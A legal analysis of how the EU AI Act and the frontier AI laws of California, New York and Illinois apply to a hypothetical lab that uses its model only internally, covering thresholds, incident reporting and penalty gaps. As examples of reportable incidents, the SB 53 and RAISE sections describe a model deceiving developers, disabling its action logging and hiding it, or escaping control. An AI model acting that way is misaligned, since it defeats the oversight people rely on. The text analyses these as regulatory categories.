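Signing the Code doesn't make a company a provider, and a lab that thinks it isn't a provider has little reason to sign. Oddly, this means the example lab, which uses its model only internally, has made no promise to describe that use, although OpenAI, which sells its models to the public, has promised to describe what it does with them internally.

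### Three versions of the example lab

The answers depend on where the lab's staff work and what it sells. The table separates the rules for systems from the duties for models, and gives two cases for a lab that sells something.

| Version of the lab | Rules for AI systems | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All work in California | Not covered | Not covered |
| Research office in Paris, where staff use the model | Covered, unless the sole purpose is scientific research | Arguable |
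| Drug found with the model in California, sold in the EU | Arguable | Arguable |
| Software patch written by the model in California, sold in the EU | Covered | Arguable |

**If all the lab's work is in California**, it has put a system into service, but not in the EU, where it has no staff and sends no output. The model's systemic risk makes no difference, because the lab doesn't need the exception. SSI lists no office in the EU, so judging by what it has published, it belongs in this group. An employee who logged in while on holiday in the EU might raise a technical question about whether the Act applies, which the lab could avoid by blocking access from there.

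If the lab opens a research office in Paris and the staff there start using its coding tools, the lab has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. It is also a deployer with an office in the Union. Both conclusions come from the Act's articles, so the system is covered unless the research exemption in Article 2(6) applies. A Paris team that only studied how the model works internally would have a fair claim to that exemption if it used a separate system built for that purpose, but not if it shared the Californian engineers' coding tools.

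It is arguable, but not certain, that the duties for the model apply. To impose them, the Commission would have to show that Recital 97 can extend the meaning of placing on the market, that the research exclusions don't apply, and that models with systemic risk don't get the exception for internal processes. If the lab also used the model to screen job applicants in Paris, the last point would be much easier to show, because that use affects people's rights and so the exception would also not apply under the guidelines.

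If the Commission won, the lab's duties would extend well beyond its Paris office, because they attach to the model. Giving ten people in France access could oblige the lab to assess the risks of everything its Californian staff do with the model, and to report a theft from a Californian server. The AI Office's new right to inspect business premises would also cover the Paris office. The lab could avoid all this by not giving that office access to the model.

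A lab that sells a drug or a software patch developed with its model has customers, though they never use the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the lab's internal use of the model could therefore count as placing it on the market, if that use is essential to what the lab sells. The Act might then apply if the lab sells in the EU, but not if it sells only to Americans, because the model wouldn't be on the EU market.

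The lab's best defence is that Recital 97 requires a system in service in the EU, and its system runs in California. The guidelines' example doesn't mention the system, so under the example alone, Europeans buying the product might be enough. The lab would reply that an example in non-binding guidelines can't be broader than the recital it comes from.

The lab could also dispute the word "essential". The model may have been essential to finding the drug, but a factory can make the pills without it. Similarly, a software patch sold once would work without the model. But a subscription that used the model to search European customers' code for flaws every night would stop if the model did. That service comes close to being covered, even though the customers would never have access to the model.

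The two products also differ under the rule on output. A patch that the model wrote is content produced by an AI system, and customers in the EU use it, so the rules for systems apply to the lab. For the drug, the system's output was a suggestion about a molecule, which the lab's chemists used in California. The pill itself isn't the output of an AI system. If the lab sent the model's predictions to a manufacturer in Germany, the rules would be more likely to apply to the drug work too.

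## California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 covers the example lab. It applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, whether or not outsiders use it, so the doubts about markets and supply under European law don't arise. But most of its duties depend on revenue or release, and the statute's penalty section sets no civil penalty for violating the few that apply to the lab.

### Who is a frontier developer

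SB 53's definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The full act is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to foundation models (broadly, those trained on wide-ranging data for a wide range of tasks). Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it. A lab that spent 6×10^25 operations on its main run and another 5×10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model.

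A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Starting a run is enough if the developer intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Suppose again that the example lab started training on 1 April and ran at a steady rate for 100 days. It became a frontier developer on 1 April, although the model did not pass that threshold until around 20 May. The law firm Nelson Mullins advises that a developer remains subject to the law for a model even if its compute use later falls below the threshold.

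It is less clear whether the lab had to report incidents in the weeks before 20 May. The reporting duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If the half-trained model had deceived its developers on 10 May, after about 0.8×10^26 operations, the lab could argue that it had no frontier model yet. A court would probably reject that argument, because under the statute the lab had been training a frontier model since the first day.

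A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The example lab, which earns no revenue, isn't one. An affiliate is a person who controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with the developer, directly or through intermediaries. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control, points out that all of a company's revenue counts, whatever it sells. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer because of its grocery sales.

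Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access doesn't count if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. The lab's own staff are not third parties, so even heavy internal use isn't deployment.

SB 53 has no exemption for research, so the example lab can't avoid the act by calling its work science. The act also has no clause on territory. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), another law firm, advises that coverage extends beyond companies based in California "if models are made available". A lab in Texas that made nothing available to anyone could argue that the act doesn't cover it. The example lab and SSI can't make that argument because both are in California.

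Few companies were known to be frontier developers when the law took effect on 1 January 2026. That month, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. The number has probably grown since. Any such list would omit a lab that trained its model in secret.

### Each duty and its trigger

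| Trigger | Duty | Section | Does the example lab owe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | 22757.12(a)–(b) | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 22757.12(d) | No |
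| Revenue above $500 million | Make no materially false statement about following the framework | 22757.12(e)(1)(B) | No |
| Revenue above $500 million | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Labor Code 1107.1(e) | No |
| Deployment | Publish a short transparency report | 22757.12(c)(1) | Only if it deploys |
| Deployment and revenue above $500 million | Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to that report | 22757.12(c)(2) | No |
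| Training alone | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 22757.13(c) | Yes |
| Training alone | Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | 22757.12(e)(1)(A) | Yes |
| Training alone | Neither silence nor punish employees who report certain dangers and violations; tell them their rights | Labor Code 1107.1(a)–(d) | Yes |

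Several of the duties that do not apply to the lab would be relevant to it. A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries that a large developer sends every three months to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, cover only internal use. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. That is a good reason to require summaries from a lab that never deploys anything, but such a lab has to send them only if it or an affiliate has large revenue.

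The state would in any case learn less from the summaries than one might expect. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that officials receive no underlying test data and cannot independently verify what a developer tells them. It also notes that a framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", but the statute doesn't define "extensively". The act doesn't directly require outside evaluation either, though *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that four large companies gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models. Because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a developer that made none in a quarter might have nothing to send.

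For a developer below the revenue line, the transparency report is brief and contains nothing about catastrophic risk. It gives the developer's website and a contact method, along with the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A lab must publish the report even if it deploys the model privately. If the example lab let one drug company use its model under a confidential contract, it would have to post the report on its website by the time access began. It could redact trade secrets, but it would have to keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of material it had removed and why, as far as it could without revealing the secrets.

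Access for outside safety testers wouldn't trigger the report. A trial for investors is harder to classify. If a fund tried the model for a week before investing, the lab would argue that the fund was evaluating the model. That argument would fail if the fund's analysts then used the model for months in their own work. The August 2026 rumours about SSI's testers don't settle whether any such access was for evaluating the model.

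### Critical safety incidents

Incident reporting is the most substantial duty that the example lab owes. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
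4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

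The first kind of incident leaves out most thefts of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the example lab's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab wouldn't have to tell California. It also usually wouldn't have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server, unless the escape injured someone or involved the deception described in the fourth kind. A late change to the bill limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to the Assembly committee's list of changes.

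The fourth kind requires no injury, so it is the one that a lab using its model only internally is most likely to encounter. Suppose the example lab's model, while writing code, switched off the logging of its actions and hid the change from the engineers. That would be deception to subvert monitoring outside a test, but the lab would still have to decide whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab would make that judgement alone, using evidence that no outsider had seen, and if it preferred not to report, it could decide that it had found an ordinary bug. An episode like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 can raise the same question.

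The 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a lab that monitors its model poorly may never have anything to report. Developers and members of the public report incidents through an online portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 Cal OES must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information from them.

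The ban on false statements limits what the lab may tell people about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require the lab to tell them anything. A company that says as little publicly as SSI could hardly break it. The ban would matter if the example lab told the public that its model had never evaded the lab's controls when the staff knew otherwise. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The Institute for Law & AI describes the ban as applying to large developers, but the statute limits only the part about following a framework to large developers.

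### The missing penalty

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. The section doesn't mention other frontier developers. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

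If the example lab's model deceived its engineers in a way that met the definition of a critical safety incident, and the lab concealed it, the lab would break the reporting rule in section 22757.13. The Attorney General could not collect a penalty under section 22757.15 for this, for lying about catastrophic risk, or for deploying the model without a transparency report.

Not all legal guides make clear that SB 53's penalties fall only on large frontier developers. Clifford Chance (2025) says that "noncompliant frontier developers" face penalties of up to $1 million, and the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) gives the same figure without explaining who can owe it. Wilson Sonsini correctly describes the penalties as falling on large frontier developers. The statute's wording is unchanged in the codified section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026).

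The gap may have come from late redrafting. In July 2025 the bill placed duties only on "large developers", according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so the penalty section had no other group to cover. Amendments in early September raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and added a lower tier of frontier developers, but left that tier out of the penalty section. The new text went into print only days before the committee's hearing on 11 September.

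The result is hard to dismiss as a mistake, though. The committee's September analysis accurately described the penalty as one for large frontier developers, so legislators could have known what they were voting for. The act's findings also mention a wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The example lab is small but not behind the frontier, and the Legislature may not have had such a company in mind. Even with the act's instruction to interpret it liberally, a court is unlikely to add such a company to a penalty section that leaves it out.

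SB 1047, SB 53's predecessor, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, based its penalties on the cost of training compute. According to the committee, a developer whose model caused certain harms or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have owed up to 10% of that cost for a first offence and up to 30% for a repeat. For the example lab's $280 million run, the maximums would have been $28 million and $84 million.

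### What employees and the state can still do

A duty is still law even if breaking it carries no penalty. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency or a superior, and the Institute for Law & AI explains that this includes violations of SB 53. An engineer could therefore tell the Attorney General that the example lab had concealed an incident and be legally protected from retaliation, even though SB 53 provides no fine for the concealment.

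SB 53 gives further rights to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk even when the lab has broken no law. For this purpose the Labor Code defines critical safety incidents more broadly, including a theft of weights that causes only loss of property, and doesn't limit them to models above 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that on a broad reading anyone who works on information security could be a covered employee, which might include a sizeable part of a staff of 60.

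SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors, including outside testers and auditors. The Assembly committee notes that late amendments removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The exclusion could matter a good deal at a small lab, which may hire outsiders to do the work that would reveal a dangerous model.

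If the example lab dismissed a covered employee for making a protected report, the employee could sue. The employee would have to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway, for legitimate reasons. A court could order the lab to stop the retaliation while the case continued, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order. If the employee won, the court could make the lab pay their legal fees. The state's Labor Commissioner can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which the Institute for Law & AI calls "meagre" even compared with SB 53's own penalties.

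These suits protect the person who reports a problem, but they don't make the lab report the incident or fix its model. Private parties have no right to enforce SB 53's other provisions, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

The Attorney General may also be able to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. SB 53 does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and courts have long allowed plaintiffs to use the Unfair Competition Law against violations of other statutes, including some that provide no remedy of their own. The Attorney General can use it to seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalty would be negligible for a company with $7 billion, but an injunction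 could force the lab to file the missing report.

The lab would object that the Legislature chose to spare smaller developers and that the Attorney General can't undo that choice through a different statute. The objection is stronger against the $2,500 penalty than against an injunction, because section 22757.15 covers only penalties. Steptoe, Wilson Sonsini and the Institute for Law & AI don't discuss this route in their guides, and it should be treated as untested.

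The state would have to find out that the lab had trained a frontier model before using any of these powers. Kwon and Casper note that California has no register of frontier developers. If the lab had published nothing, the state would probably first learn of the model through a call from an employee.

### If the lab starts selling in March 2027

Suppose the example lab opens its model to customers on 1 March 2027 and earns $600 million by the end of December. SB 53 counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, and the lab earned nothing from customers in 2026, so it does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028.

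The lab must publish the short transparency report by 1 March 2027. Over the next ten months it takes in $60 million a month from customers, an annual rate of $720 million. During that time it has no duty to publish a safety framework or any assessment of catastrophic risk, and it faces no penalty under section 22757.15 even if it fails to publish the short report.

The statute gives newly large developers no grace period, so on January 1 the lab would need a framework on its website and an anonymous reporting channel for its staff. Its first summary of internal-use risk would be due by about the end of March 2028, unless it told the state that it was following another reasonable schedule. It wouldn't have to redo the transparency report for the model it was already selling. The longer version of that report, which includes a summary of risk assessments, is required when a large developer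 deploys a new or substantially modified model, so the public might not see that summary until the lab's next release.

The same delay applies when revenue falls. If revenue fell to $400 million in 2028, the lab would remain large for the rest of that year and cease to be large on 1 January 2029. The statute uses the preceding calendar year, although Steptoe's guide refers to the preceding fiscal year. The difference matters for a company whose accounts run from July to June.

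### Whether an investor's revenue counts

Steptoe describes a developer's affiliates as "potentially including major investors", but the statute's definition requires control, and a big investment doesn't necessarily give the investor control. If every major investor counted, the example lab might already be a large frontier developer, since a company that can invest billions often has more than $500 million in revenue.

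SB 53 doesn't define control. California's Corporations Code, which describes affiliates in very similar words, generally defines it as the power to direct a corporation's management and policies. If a court borrowed that definition, the answer would depend on the investor's rights:

- **A chipmaker with 12% of the votes and one of seven board seats** can't direct the lab. It isn't an affiliate, and its revenue doesn't count.
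- **A fund with 30% of the votes and a veto over the annual budget** can block decisions but can't make them, so it probably isn't an affiliate. If its contract also let it choose the chief executive, it probably would be.
- **A company with 55% of the votes** can normally elect the board. It is an affiliate, and if it has more than $500 million in revenue, the lab is a large frontier developer.

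SSI looks most like the first case. If Nvidia had invested the reported $5 billion at SSI's April 2025 valuation of $32 billion, it would have received about 14% of the company, and a higher valuation would have given it less. Nvidia could have undisclosed special rights, but a stake of that size wouldn't normally give it control. SSI's need for Nvidia's chips doesn't give Nvidia control either, because a supplier can have great influence over a customer without running it.

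Common control is a more likely way for a lab without sales to become a large frontier developer. If a founder held most of the votes in both the lab and an established company, the two would be affiliates. xAI may be an example of common control. The Institute for Law & AI didn't count it as a large frontier developer in January 2026, but Elon Musk was then running both xAI and SpaceX. If Musk controlled both in the legal sense, SpaceX's revenue counted towards xAI's total.

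Nelson Mullins advises developers to check their "consolidated gross revenue (including affiliates)". Consolidated accounts normally cover a company and its subsidiaries, so to include affiliates, a lab also has to check the revenue of its parent and any sister companies.

A takeover could make the lab a large frontier developer much faster than sales would. The statute counts the preceding year's revenue of the developer and "its affiliates," which seems to mean its current affiliates. If a company with $10 billion in annual revenue bought the example lab in June 2027, the lab would probably qualify that month.

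### Whether interest counts as revenue

SB 53 doesn't define "gross revenues" either, so interest might count. Even at 4.5% a year, the example lab's $7 billion would earn only $315 million, which is below the threshold. The amount needed to pass it is:

$500 million ÷ 0.045 ≈ $11.1 billion.

If interest counts as revenue, a lab that held slightly more than this amount for a whole calendar year would become a large frontier developer even if it had no customers. This reading of the statute is untested.

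This argument has some merit. "Gross" suggests everything that comes in, before any deductions. The Legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to consider whether the definition of large frontier developer should change "so that it applies to well-resourced frontier developers", and a lab with $11 billion in the bank is well resourced.

The narrower reading is probably better. In ordinary accounting, revenue is what a company earns from its main business, and interest on spare cash is listed separately as other income. Similarly, California's corporate tax rules for dividing a company's income between states define "gross receipts" broadly enough to include interest, but exclude what a company earns from managing its own cash. A court would also hesitate to expose a company to penalties based on an undefined term.

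Counting interest as revenue would also make the test odd, because a lab could fall below the threshold by spending its money on an enormous training run but stay above it by leaving the money in the bank. At 3% interest, a lab would need $16.7 billion to earn $500 million a year. SSI has raised too little to earn that much at either rate.

The Department of Technology could recommend a clearer definition in its first recommendations, which are due by 1 January 2027 under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code (reproduced by Public.Law). It must consider how easily outsiders could verify that a developer is covered, which counts against any test based on a private company's bank balance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves any change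 to the Legislature, so the department can only advise.

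## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill that based a developer's duties on how much it had spent on training. The example lab would have had all of those duties if it had done some of its work in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on a rewrite, and the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 uses California's revenue test, which the lab doesn't meet. Illinois adopted the same test in July 2026.

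### The spending test New York dropped

The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, that both houses passed put its duties on "large developers". These were developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, or one that cost more than $5 million and was made by distillation, the use of a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

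The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, calculated at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. A lab that owned its chips, or got them cheaply from an investor, would have reported the same cost as a lab that rented them at the market rate. The example lab's run cost about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour, and it would have passed $100 million at any price above 72 cents. The lab would therefore have qualified as a large developer even though it had no product or revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named SSI as an example of a company without revenue that this test could reach.

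Some summaries, such as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), add a condition that the developer spent more than $5 million on a single model. That condition was in an earlier draft, which a reader quotes in the comments on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*. In the bill that passed, the $5 million figure applies only to distilled models. The earlier draft also had a provision for anyone who "sets out to train" a large enough model. The legislature dropped it, so the bill as passed would have covered the example lab only once it had finished training.

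The most important difference for a lab without products was the bill's definition of "deploy", which included "to use a frontier model". The bill made exceptions for training or developing "the frontier model", for evaluating that model or other frontier models, and for complying with the law. Some of what the example lab's staff do with their model might count as developing that same model. Using it to build a successor wouldn't, because the exceptions cover other models only for evaluation. On this reading, the lab would have deployed its model when its staff first used it to work on the next one.

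Before that day, the lab would have had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It would also have needed safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill prohibited using the model if doing so would still have created such a risk. California has no such ban, and neither does New York's final law.

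The duty to report safety incidents didn't depend on deployment. It covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of any of these duties and up to $30 million for later ones.

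### Why the test changed

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back some stricter terms, and Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed the bill, so it seems to have been in force for about a week in March before the amendment moved the start to 2027.

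Hochul's official reason for the rewrite was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This objection to unclear duties doesn't explain why revenue should decide who has them. The industry group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the alignment with California because companies would face less of a patchwork of state rules. Axios reported that AI companies had been asking for a law closer to SB 53.

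None of these statements explains why revenue would be a better measure than spending. New York most likely adopted the revenue test along with the rest of California's text. The effect on labs like SSI was publicly known, though. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the test based on computing cost among the things the bill's sponsors wanted and lost. It also points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital but have little or no revenue, and that the old test would have reached Chinese companies, which generally have lower revenue too.

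### What the lab owes from January 2027

The final law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, shares its main definitions with California's. The example lab is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it has few duties, if the law covers its model at all. It must report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it deploys the model, which now means giving it to outsiders, it must publish the same brief transparency report as in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York left out SB 53's whistleblower protections. Staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law.

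New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives 15 days. The 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose the example lab has a New York office, and at 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March 2027 an engineer discovers that the model has switched off the logging of its actions and hidden the change. If those facts support a reasonable belief that this was a critical safety incident, the report is due by 10 a.m. on Monday. California would allow until 20 March. The lab can't wait until it is certain, but, as in California, it still judges for itself whether the deception was serious enough to report.

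The shorter deadline applies to fewer events than the 2025 bill covered. The lab would probably have had to report a harmless theft of its weights under that bill, but New York adopted California's narrower definition, which excludes such thefts.

The amendment also removed distilled models from the definition of a frontier model. The example lab could use its large model to train a small one, sell the small one, and keep the large one for its staff. Under the 2025 bill, the small model would have been a frontier model if training it cost more than $5 million. Now it counts only if its own training took more than 10^26 operations. Below that threshold, the lab could sell it without publishing a transparency report, and customers might never learn that the larger model existed.

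### The ownership disclosure and the fee

Section 1428 has no counterpart in California. To "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, even in part, a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay its share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. These requirements come closer than any other duty in the state laws to a condition on training itself. They are not quite a licensing requirement, because the section does not expressly allow the office to reject a complete statement.

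The statement gives the developer's names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the preceding five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or other reported facts change materially.

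The example lab doesn't have to file anything, because only large frontier developers, which are already over the $500 million revenue line, must do so. That is unfortunate, because a list of the lab's owners would help an official work out whether it belongs to a larger group whose revenue counts towards the $500 million. If SSI had to file, the state would learn whether Nvidia's stake is near the 14% that press reports imply. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. This will give New York a partial register of frontier developers, which California lacks, but a lab without revenue won't be on it.

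The lab also pays no fee, because the office divides its running costs among large frontier developers. The law requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether these are equal or depend on a company's size. If the example lab reported an incident, the office would have to review the report using the large developers' fees.

### When a model is in New York

Under section 1425, the law covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. The 2025 bill had the same limit, so it would not have covered the example lab while all the lab's work was in California, even under the old spending test.

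Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York. The statute also covers developing or operating a model in the state, which a lab can do without making the model available to anyone. This difference determines whether the law reaches the example lab.

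If the lab rented a data centre near Buffalo for a tenth of its training run, it would have developed the model partly in New York, even if none of its staff ever went there. The same would be true if researchers in a Manhattan office wrote part of the training code. The answer is less clear if the Manhattan staff only use a finished model that runs on servers in California. The lab could argue that the model operates where the servers are. That argument works fairly well for an engineer typing questions into a chat window, but less well for an agent that edits files and runs programs on a computer in Manhattan.

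The legal consequences of having an office are much clearer for the lab in New York than in Paris, where its duties for the model depend on how much weight a court gives Recital 97. SSI lists no office in New York, so whether the RAISE Act applies to it could depend on where its rented computers are.

### Penalties, and an undefined "large frontier model"

The new section 1427 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the section covers only large frontier developers, so the example lab could conceal an incident in its New York office and owe nothing under it. The amendment also dropped the 2025 bill's express right to seek an injunction. The RAISE Act doesn't limit remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General might still sue under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent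 illegality in business. One concealed incident might not be enough, and this use of section 63(12) is untested.

Section 1428(5) contains a second penalty, which the office can impose on "any person" who has not filed the required disclosure and who builds, releases or runs a "large frontier model" partly in the state. The law defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". One could argue that the phrase means a very large model, whoever made it, and that a model trained with twice the threshold amount of compute qualifies.

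The argument is weak because the penalty is for missing a disclosure "as required by this section", and the section requires disclosures only from large frontier developers. The drafters most likely meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. The lab has raised $7 billion, and even if it lost, it would owe only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

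### What the office could add by regulation

Section 1429 authorises the new office to make rules to implement the law and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as providing further information after an incident or sending safety frameworks to the office. Morrison Foerster calls this "broad rulemaking authority". Most of the law's heavier duties refer to large frontier developers, but section 1429 doesn't, and the legislature's findings call for mandatory disclosures by "frontier developers" in general. There is a reasonable case that the office could impose some requirements on a lab without revenue.

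The office could almost certainly require any frontier developer that reports an incident to follow up with more detail, because the developer already has to make the report. A rule requiring every frontier developer in New York to notify the office that it has trained a frontier model would go further, but it would still fit the section's wording. That rule would do a lot of good for very little paperwork, since the state would at least know that the example lab existed.

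A rule making the lab publish a full safety framework would probably fail in court. The legislature gave that duty to large frontier developers, and it chose a revenue test after first passing a bill with a spending test. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules, partly because the legislature had repeatedly tried and failed to settle the question itself. An agency that revived a test the legislature had just replaced would be in a worse position. A lab could also point out that "may consider" is weaker than "may impose".

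Like the law itself, any such rule could cover only models with some connection to New York, and section 1427 would provide no penalty if a lab below the revenue threshold ignored it. From 2028 the office must also write a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to the law. The report is a more direct way than a rule to raise the question of labs without revenue, though only the legislature could act on it.

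### Illinois

The Illinois law is SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but large frontier developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) is a useful summary, but it compares the act with New York's 2025 text, so the $100 million cost test it mentions is out of date.

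The Illinois law has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the example lab again falls below the revenue threshold. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, where the California and New York laws use "has trained". Because the example lab finished training some time ago, a lawyer might argue that it no longer "trains" anything. A court would probably disagree, because the duty to publish a report when a model goes to outsiders would then lapse by the time it was needed. The Illinois definition also omits the other states' reference to compute that a developer "intends to use", so it is less clear that a lab is covered before its run has passed 10^26 operations.

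The Illinois law doesn't count access to a model as deployment if the main purpose is developing, evaluating or "researching" the model. The example lab could therefore let a university team study its model without having to publish a transparency report.

The main new requirement is a yearly audit, which applies only to large frontier developers. The developer must hire an outside auditor that has experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report,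 the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary.

The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, which is narrower than the audit of all the developer's obligations under the act that Levi and colleagues describe. Section 10 covers the framework, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, but not incident reporting, which is in section 15. The auditor checks whether the developer did what the section requires, and doesn't have to test the model. Even so, an auditor could compare a summary of internal risks with the records behind it, which Californian officials have no clear way to do. That comparison would be most useful at a lab that never releases its model, but the act doesn't require the example lab to have an auditor.

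Both laws would impose duties on the lab if it grew. If it started selling in March 2027 and became a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, as in the Californian example, Illinois would require a framework that day, and the audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 31 March. New York would allow no such period for the disclosure statement, so from 1 January the lab could not lawfully operate its model there until it had filed the statement and paid. Illinois has almost the same disclosure rule, with yearly renewal.

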